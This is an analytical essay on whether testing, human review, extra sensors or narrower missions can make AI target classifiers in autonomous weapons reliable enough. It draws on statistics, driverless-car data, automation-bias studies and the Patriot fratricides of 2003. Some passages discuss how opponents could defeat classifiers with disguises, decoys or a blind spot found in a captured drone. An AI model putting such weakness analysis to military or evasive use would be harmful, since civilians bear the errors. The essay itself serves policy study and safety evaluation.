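The rewrite could also change which systems the directive covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, a classifier at a distant headquarters could face the same tests as one on a drone.

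### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A group of government experts has been negotiating a draft text, which was still open to change ahead of the convention's review conference in November 2026.

The draft of 5 June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Under the draft, Sari reports, armed forces must use them only in accordance with the laws of war. An earlier version had "may" instead of "must", and every delegation supported the change. The draft also calls for human judgement and control, though not constant direct control, and for systems that are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Like the older law and the American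 directive, it does not define "adequately".

Delegations disagreed about which weapons the text should cover. Some wanted it to apply if a machine either identified or selected the target before attacking. They feared that a country could otherwise have a soldier approve every target the software proposed without really checking it, and then claim that the weapon was not autonomous. Others wanted the text to apply only if the machine identified, selected and attacked the target, so that it would not restrict existing weapons they consider lawful. The June draft follows the second approach.

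Several delegations also complained that "human judgement and control" is too vague and that countries understand it differently. Military policies have the same weakness. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Whatever wording a policy uses, experiments are needed to find out whether human supervision actually catches a classifier's mistakes.

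### Reliability and permissibility

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated that the most capable general-purpose AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in such weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive measures against the company.

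Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic objected that the technology makes too many mistakes, while the Pentagon holds that the armed forces are responsible for using it lawfully. In a June 2026 statement that appears in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon placed that responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But the law specifies no error rate, so a promise of lawful use does not settle how reliable a model has to be.

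The Pentagon also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that need no operator once activated.

The dispute is weak evidence for or against target classifiers because it concerned large general-purpose models, while image recognition on board a weapon usually relies on a small vision model trained for that task. Such a model could be better than Claude at recognising one type of tank and much worse at detecting when a scene makes no sense.

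In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated target identification and selection could make war less dangerous for civilians, because it can allow weapons to strike more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage. This is plausible for some tasks, since Maven's software found the shepherd much faster than the analyst did. But the paper claims only that automation can have this benefit, and soldiers did better than software in the reported comparison on tanks. To support the argument in a particular case, a developer would have to compare people and software on the same images, including images of civilians and of disguised targets.

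About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a complete ban on autonomous weapons. Much more accurate classifiers would ease some of their concerns, such as the risk of accidents and of attacks on civilians, but not others. The legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion, and that an automated system cannot do this however well it recognises targets. The ICRC would ban only autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and those that target people directly. It would restrict the rest.

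Supporters of a ban also worry about accountability. Trumbull explains that the laws of war hold soldiers liable for civilian deaths only when they fail to make reasonable, good-faith judgements with the information they had or should have had. If a weapon passed its tests and then mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle in unforeseen conditions, the commander might have broken no rule. A lower error rate would make such deaths rarer without resolving who is accountable for them.

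## Could testing show that errors are rare enough?

Neither the laws of war nor the Pentagon's directive sets a maximum error rate for target classifiers. If a government set one, such as one wrong label in 1,000, a developer could use a few thousand tests to show that a classifier met it. But the tests would have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use, which in war depend partly on the opponent.

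### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that a classifier mislabels a random test image. If the tests are independent, the chance that it labels all $n$ images correctly is $(1-p)^n$. After a run without errors, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

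According to what statisticians call the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without an error to show that a classifier makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show fewer than 1 in 100,000. If the developer had planned to allow one error, the first claim would take about 4,700 tests.

The developer has to choose the test plan in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a version of the same formula in ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars, and warns that extending a test after a failure makes it too easy to approve an unsafe system. Retraining and trying again has a similar effect. A classifier that errs on an average of 1 in 1,000 images has a 5% chance of classifying 3,000 test images without an error. If a developer submits 20 versions with that error rate, each tested on new images, the chance that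 at least one passes is 64%.

Independent images are harder to collect than a large number of images. Suppose a tester has 3,000 frames from 30 drone videos, and each video follows one truck along one road. A classifier that recognises the truck in the first frame will probably recognise it in the next 99. If all the frames of a video were right or wrong together, the tester would have only 30 independent tests, and the rule of three would give a limit of about 10%, not 0.1%.

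Most videos fall between these extremes. If each video has $m$ frames and the errors on two frames of the same video have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent tests is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The 3,000 frames are worth about 275 independent tests if $\rho=0.1$, and about 59 if $\rho=0.5$. A tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a run without errors, so the cautious choice is to count each video as one test. Even that may overstate the number of independent tests if all 30 videos come from the same test range in the same week.

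### When targets are rare

Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are targets. Its classifier finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. On average, it flags 47.5 targets and 99.5 other vehicles, so about 32% of its flags are correct. If a distribution shift raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the classifier wrongly flags about 498 vehicles, and only about 9% of its flags are correct. It still finds 95% of the targets, so a test that used only pictures of targets would not reveal the change.

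In this example, for 99% of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 21,000 non-targets. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 62,000 tests without a false alarm. Demonstrating the rate needed for 99.9% would take about 630,000. All of these tests would have to be on vehicles that are not targets, including the buses, ambulances and farm machinery that most resemble targets.

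### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

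This result doesn't rule out adequate testing of a target classifier that must be right 999 times in 1,000, which is a much easier standard to meet. The number of decisions matters more than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month and testers could run each one in a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 days. A weapon may make few decisions to strike, which reduces the testing needed, but its detector examines many frames per second, and any of them could produce a false target. Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each test, which can take much longer than running the software.

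Fixing errors as they appear doesn't remove the need for long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, but the total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A classifier's developers would likewise find its common mistakes long before its rare ones.

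A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because retraining can change millions of values at once, so clean results from earlier tests are weak evidence about the new version. The developer can quickly test the new version on a stored set of labelled images. But if the developer retrained the network to handle a new disguise, the stored set won't contain it, and only a few dozen pictures of it may exist.

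Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should expect after a long run without failures. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the chance that it survives another period $t$ after running for $t_0$ without a failure is

$$P(\text{no failure for another }t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. By the same reasoning, a classifier that has labelled 3,000 inputs correctly has about a 50% chance of getting the next 3,000 right. An observer with good reasons to trust the system could be more optimistic, but would need evidence for those reasons too. If a developer's last five classifiers all met their requirements, and nothing else is known, a similar calculation gives the sixth a 6/7 (86%) chance of meeting its requirements.

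Building two classifiers separately and acting only when they agree could reduce the number of tests needed if their errors were independent. If each wrongly flagged 1 civilian truck in 1,000, both would then flag the same truck only once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish this independence at very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are difficult for every separately built version, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. A civilian truck in fog could be such an input.

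According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers in 2013. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would need to observe about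 96 deaths.

Later estimates of the miles needed were also in the billions. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate from Volvo that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 50% improvement on human drivers, and one from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, that it would take 30 billion to show a 99.9% improvement. According to the paper, the models behind these estimates relied on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

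Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost as far as the smallest of these figures. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, so a comparison based on deaths alone is still weak. Waymo's evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because serious injuries are more common than deaths. Its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers on similar roads.

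Waymo has an interest in this result, but independent research also favours its cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in only one of the four markets, Austin. The Austin figure may rest on few crashes, since the city accounts for less than a tenth of Waymo's miles even now, but it illustrates why a good average doesn't guarantee a good result in each place.

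Conditions can change between testing and use, even within one city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, describes a driverless fleet in San Francisco. Its early test areas had a lower crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense areas, and the usual crash rate on its routes was over 30% above the county average. A developer who ignored this change would have underestimated how many crashes to expect.

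### Why a clean test record may not transfer

The rule of three limits the error rate only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose no kind of image is more than $M$ times as common in use as in the tests. Then the error rate in use is at most $M$ times the error rate in testing, and after $n$ clean tests

$$\text{error rate in use}\le M\cdot\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1% if $M=10$. If $M=1{,}000$, the limit is 100%, which is no guarantee. No finite value of $M$ applies if the classifier receives an input that the tests could never have included.

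An opponent can also make a rare weakness common, as in the earlier example of the paint schemes. If only 1 in 2,000 test vehicles has the scheme that defeats the classifier, there is a 22% chance that a random sample of 3,000 vehicles won't include it and the classifier will pass. A larger random sample would probably include this scheme, but it can't include one that nobody has invented yet.

The paper on ISO 21448 notes that developers must show that their test drives cover the relevant hazards, including unknown ones, for example by choosing routes carefully. This is already difficult on public roads. Weapon testers would also have to predict what the enemy will do after capturing and studying a few of the weapons.

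### Getting more from a limited number of tests

Testers can set a requirement for each condition instead of relying on one average. This would reveal a classifier that works in sunshine but fails in snow. Demonstrating an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 conditions takes about 60,000 tests without an error. Testing every combination of six kinds of weather, five landscapes, four viewing angles and ten disguises would take 3.6 million, because there are 1,200 combinations. The developer could test fewer combinations by assuming that results in light and heavy fog predict those in moderate fog. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often lacks a simple measure of stress that would justify such an assumption, and the changes in model rankings in CNS-Bench suggest that this warning applies to image classifiers too.

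Test results for each condition still help in deciding where not to use a system. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, Sightline Intelligence, which sells target-recognition software, calls the conditions in a test set a "confidence envelope" and says performance isn't reliable outside it. Hodge and colleagues similarly state that a system's safety guarantees can't be assumed to hold outside the conditions its developers designed it for. An armed force could forbid the weapon's use in snow until it had passed tests in snow, though the weather may change during a mission.

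Red teams look for the worst case. One successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, even one that thousands of random tests might miss. Failure to find an attack is much weaker evidence that the system has no weakness. If a red team tries 300 disguises and none works, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, but only for disguises that the same team would invent by the same methods. The bound does not cover an opponent who has more time or a captured weapon, and who may therefore find different disguises.

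Simulation can provide far more tests than any field trial. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. It measured 0.00416 crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. But the simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects and state of the traffic lights, so the test did not measure whether the cameras and classifiers would have recognised them. A weapon simulator with the same design could show that a drone never attacks a vehicle labelled "ambulance" without testing whether the drone would recognise an ambulance.

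Developers can instead test the classifier on generated images, but the result depends on how closely those images resemble what a real sensor records. The ResNet-50 in CNS-Bench did worse on real photographs of bad weather than on generated ones. Cummings, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), argues that real-world testing of self-driving cars was essential for finding hidden failures, and that relying only on simulation for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She calls for physical test ranges and standard test protocols. Simulation is most useful for finding possible failures that testers can then reproduce on such a range.

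Formal verification replaces sampling with proof for only part of the problem. The certified defences described earlier cover small pixel changes and patches. Robey has also worked on certificates for more natural kinds of shift, with experiments on handwritten digits and the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Such a proof applies to a mathematical description of the possible changes, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the description may not match the real world. A proof about fog on one picture of a tank also does not cover a vehicle that is missing from the test set. The developer would again need a representative sample to claim that most images encountered in use would have such a certificate.

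Staged deployment gathers evidence from real use while limiting the harm. Kalra and Paddock describe how car developers use trained drivers who can take over, and later work out what the car would have done. An armed force could similarly run a classifier on surveillance flights with no authority to fire, and compare its labels with what people later learn about the vehicles. This would provide thousands of real scenes, but it would work less well behind enemy lines, where the evidence is needed most, because people often can't find out what a vehicle there was carrying.

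Later stages need honest error reports and a record of how often the system was used. Scanlon and colleagues note that the US crash-reporting order for driverless cars doesn't require companies to report the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. Similarly, a list of mistaken strikes wouldn't give an error rate without the number of vehicles the software examined. Unlike a car company, an armed force would also be collecting its evidence while fighting an opponent who changes tactics as the weapon spreads.

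### What military tests leave out

President Trump's memorandum called for standard testing methods by 3 October 2026. Neither the memorandum nor the Pentagon's directive states how many tests are enough or which civilian objects they must include.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) argues that this leaves out a basic question, whether systems recognise the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, the emblems that mark people and objects protected under the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. The article states that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It also states that the emblems appear to be missing from military training data, or that models treat them as background. Outsiders can't inspect those data, so the second claim is less certain than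 the first.

Humanitarian workers are an obvious test case because they can look like soldiers. They travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, and keep supplies in guarded compounds. Many use their own organisation's logo instead of a protected emblem. Just Security describes two strikes on civilians who had loaded water jugs into cars, in Kabul in 2021 and in southern Lebanon in 2023. It suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged the cars, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how those targets were selected.

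The article proposes that the Pentagon's director of operational testing introduce pass/fail tests that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that a system had passed tests for the humanitarian organisations and civilian conditions in their region.

This is practical because testers can photograph marked ambulances without waiting for a war. By the rule of three, 300 independent trials without a recommended strike would let the tester claim a failure rate below about 1% in those conditions. Trials with clean emblems in daylight would not cover emblems obscured by dust or too distant to read. A thermal camera may not record a painted cross, so a weapon that relies on thermal imaging at night would need separate tests and perhaps a different way to recognise ambulances.

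An enemy might also paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Just Security replies that the law forbids this and that such abuse does not release an attacker from the duty to protect civilians. Testers could include falsely marked trucks and check that the system refers them to a person. A classifier that ignored the emblem would handle those trucks well but fail the test on real ambulances.

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require systems to be certified before the government awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its tests, representative training data, suitable uses and known failure modes. A commander could then see, for example, that a vehicle classifier's training data and tests included no snow, but the card could not list failures that nobody had found.

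In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) also want proof before deployment, and argue that testers should examine the whole process, including the data, the interface and the people who use the output under time pressure. They report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to check information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. This figure measures speed, but a test of civilian protection would also have to count the schools, clinics and occupied homes that the faster check missed.

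## Do human operators, extra sensors or narrower missions make up for the weaknesses?

If tests can't show that a classifier is reliable enough on its own, an armed force can have a person review its labels, add sensors that check one another, or use the weapon only where mistakes are unlikely. How many errors an added check removes depends mostly on whether it fails in the same situations as the classifier.

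### Do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in an earlier nine-country experiment (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

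When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

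Both groups also "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to it. The number of trials behind the figure roughly matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The experiment therefore shows how often bad advice led people into error, but not how often they would correct a classifier. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the wider military.

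*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study with a more realistic task, used a close replica of a real targeting tool in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

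Reluctance to approve strikes is not the same as skill at spotting bad ones. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let $a_w$ and $a_r$ be the shares of wrong and right recommendations that an operator approves. The share of approved strikes that are wrong is then

$$\frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w+(1-e)\,a_r}$$

Human review lowers the share of strikes that are wrong only if operators reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes and 100 of them are wrong. A sceptical operator who rejects 30% of both kinds approves 630 right strikes and 70 wrong ones, so 10% of the approved strikes are still wrong. An operator who rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones approves 810 right strikes and 20 wrong ones, which lowers the share to about 2.4%. To measure this benefit, researchers need to know which recommendations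 were wrong and how often operators rejected each kind.

Improving the classifier may make the operator less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

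### How well do people do on their own?

People also misidentify targets, so it is fairer to judge perception systems against human accuracy than against perfection. In the reported comparison with Maven, soldiers correctly identified more tanks than the software did but still got 16% wrong.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked Australian cadets to watch short films of a stranger approaching a soldier and decide whether to shoot. The stranger held either a weapon or something harmless. Some films had a correct label on the screen, some a wrong one and some none. In the first round, 54 cadets saw clear films and made the right decision 77.6% of the time. In the second, 27 other cadets saw darker, blurred versions and were right 69.4% of the time.

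The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. With so few participants, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The films also lasted about 20 seconds, which gave the cadets time to look for themselves. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first obvious mistake. They might have relied on the labels more under greater time pressure.

Many of the errors involved an unusually shaped camera. For a mislabeled person in military clothing and in clear view, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 94% if the person held a rifle but only 32% if they held the camera. The unfamiliar object misled the cadets, as it might a classifier, and they were usually confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

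On 29 August 2021, American personnel made a similar mistake with far worse consequences. A drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul killed three men and seven children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). One of the men, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organisation. The Intercept (2021) reports that the military had watched him from the air for eight hours.

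Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the Pentagon's review, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Janes reports that Said told reporters he had no reason to question the original intelligence, and that the error probably arose when people linked it to a specific house and car. They also failed to notice a child just before the strike. One strike can't establish a human error rate, but this one shows that hours of observation do not help much if everyone interprets what they see through the same mistaken belief.

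Human operators sometimes overrule a system that is correct. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

### Two friendly aircraft and a system that crews trusted

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. Patriot uses programmed rules instead of a neural network, but its operators also had to decide when to trust a machine's label.

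The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system's criteria, which covered missiles from all over the world, were so broad that the Tornado's descent matched them. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's equipment for answering encrypted queries had a fault, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query.

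The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown the aircraft was friendly.

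Commanders then tried to add a check before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who had studied the system for decades. Radar interference later created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptor's own sensor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

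The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Although Patriot wrongly fired on these aircraft only twice, or once per 20,500 flights, those two shots made up 18% of its 11 engagements by Hawley's count.

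### What an operator needs

An operator needs enough time to examine the target. The advocacy group ARI proposes that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. That would prevent an instant strike, but the Patriot crew had one minute and still made the wrong decision.

The number of targets matters as well as the minimum time. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. One team reviewing those 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. Hiring more reviewers would help only if each had access to the evidence needed to check a target.

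That evidence should include something the classifier did not use. An operator who sees only a box marked "military truck" can do little more than accept or reject it. The original video would be better, but if the truck is too blurred to identify, the operator and the classifier may make the same mistake. A second camera angle, a report from someone on the ground or a current list of humanitarian convoys could reveal an error that the drone's image cannot. Operators should also be able to interpret this evidence before they see the label, so that the label doesn't shape what they notice.

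Finally, the operator must be able to stop the attack, which is impossible once a drone without a radio link has taken off. Patriot operators could abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not abort the one fired at the F/A-18. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain what they had fired at.

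Training can help with these problems. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and to practise with incidents like those in Iraq. Hawley welcomed the changes but noted that total training had hardly increased. An Army general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also doubted that people can reliably supervise such systems, because they have to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens.

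### When two sensors make the same mistake

Boredom doesn't affect sensors as it does human operators, and different types of sensor measure different things. Combining their data is called sensor fusion. Li and colleagues note in their review of 3D sensing that combining flat images with 3D data can make a system more reliable, but the size of the gain depends on how often the sensors fail together.

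Let $M_1$ equal 1 if the first sensor misses a target and 0 if it detects it, and define $M_2$ in the same way for the second. If each sensor misses with probability $p$, each variable has variance $p(1-p)$. The correlation between them is their covariance divided by that variance:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{both miss})-p^2}{p(1-p)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each sensor misses 10% of targets and their errors are independent, both miss the same target 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to $0.01+0.5\times0.09$, or 5.5%. The second sensor then catches 45% of the targets the first one misses, instead of 90%.

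Weather can create such a correlation even if the sensors have nothing in common. Suppose a camera and a laser sensor each miss 5% of targets in clear air and 55% in fog, and a tenth of missions take place in fog, so each misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each type of weather, the two sensors both miss the same target 0.25% of the time in clear air and about 30% of the time in fog, or 3.25% overall. A developer who multiplied the two overall rates would expect 1%. Replacing the laser with a radar that works as well in fog as in clear air would help far more than adding a second laser.

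The designer also has to decide what the system should do when the sensors disagree. In the table, each sensor is assumed to miss 10% of targets and wrongly flag 10% of other objects.

| Rule | Correlation of errors | Targets missed | Other objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either sensor reports a target | 0 | 1% | 19% |
| Flag if either sensor reports a target | 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Flag only if both report a target | 0 | 19% | 1% |
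| Flag only if both report a target | 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |

A ship under missile attack might respond when either sensor detects a target, while a weapon that searches a road should require both sensors to agree. An opponent can exploit either rule. When one sensor is enough, a decoy has to fool only that sensor. Requiring agreement makes decoys harder to build, though not impossible, but it also means that hiding a tank from the camera is enough to protect it.

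Extra sensors do little good if the software combines them badly. The Uber car in Tempe had three types of sensor, but its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Patriot counted the missing reply from the Tornado as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so a broken transmitter strengthened the wrong classification instead of leaving the aircraft's identity uncertain. The interceptor that hit the F/A-18 also had its own sensor, but its designers built it to find a target, not to check whether the launch was a mistake.

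### One blind spot in every unit

The same reasoning applies to a fleet of drones that all run one model. Suppose 100 drones each encounter a bus of a new design, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a military vehicle. If their errors are independent, the expected number of wrong strikes is one, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If the 1% is instead the chance that the shared model has a blind spot for this design, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 drones strike a bus.

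In practice, the drones would see their buses from different angles, so their errors would not be perfectly correlated. The correlation could still be so high that sending a second drone to confirm the first one's label would not be a reliable check. An opponent who finds the blind spot in a captured drone can also exploit it against the whole fleet.

The number of Patriot batteries in Iraq added to the danger. The coalition had about 60, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead a battery to fire on one. The over-broad missile criteria were part of the system's software, so any battery that used them could have made the same mistake of classifying a descending aircraft as a missile.

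An advantage of a shared model is that a single update can correct an error in every unit. A commander could mix models from different developers, which would reduce the correlation between their errors but not eliminate it. The armed force would have to test each model separately.

### Limits on target, area and time

An armed force can also reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Let $q$ be the share of civilian vehicles that a weapon would wrongly attack, $D$ the number of new civilian vehicles it encounters per square kilometre per hour, $A$ the search area and $T$ the duration. The expected number of wrong strikes is

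$$N_{\text{wrong}}=q\,D\,A\,T$$

With $q=0.01$ and $D=5$, a five-hour search of 20 square kilometres would lead to five wrong strikes, and a one-hour search of two square kilometres would lead to 0.1. The smaller search also finds fewer targets, so the share of strikes that are wrong falls only if the commander picks a place with fewer civilians for each target. Limiting the target type can lower $q$, for instance by allowing the weapon to attack only tracked vehicles with a turret, and not trucks.

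Some targets have a signature that few civilian objects share. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives three examples of weapons that rely on such signatures: missiles that home in on radar signals, anti-tank weapons that recognise armour by radar, and defences that select incoming missiles by their speed and heading. It argues that these weapons' mistakes are fairly predictable, because a commander can work out which civilian objects fit the signature. It accepts that an anti-tank weapon might attack heavy construction vehicles, so whether it can be used lawfully depends on the location and what else is there.

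A ship's missile defence has several advantages over a drone that searches a road. Few civilian objects fly towards a ship at the speed of a missile, and a missile can't slow down to look like an airliner without taking longer to arrive. ARI adds that older defensive systems follow written rules, so engineers can trace why they fired. A drone's image of a pickup on a road that civilians also use may not show whether the pickup is a lawful target.

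The case for fixed signatures rests more on this reasoning than on measured error rates. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles supports the case, but its attacks on two friendly aircraft show that a narrow target type is not enough when the airspace is full of other things. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. But it could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and that exception allowed the crew to attack the Tornado.

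Hawley traces part of the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. An engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else would have been flying at that height, and commanders would have tolerated far more risk in a nuclear war. Patriot used similar logic lower down, where aircraft were common and tracks were more ambiguous. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, though anecdotal reports described near misses, and the Army came to trust automatic mode more than it should have.

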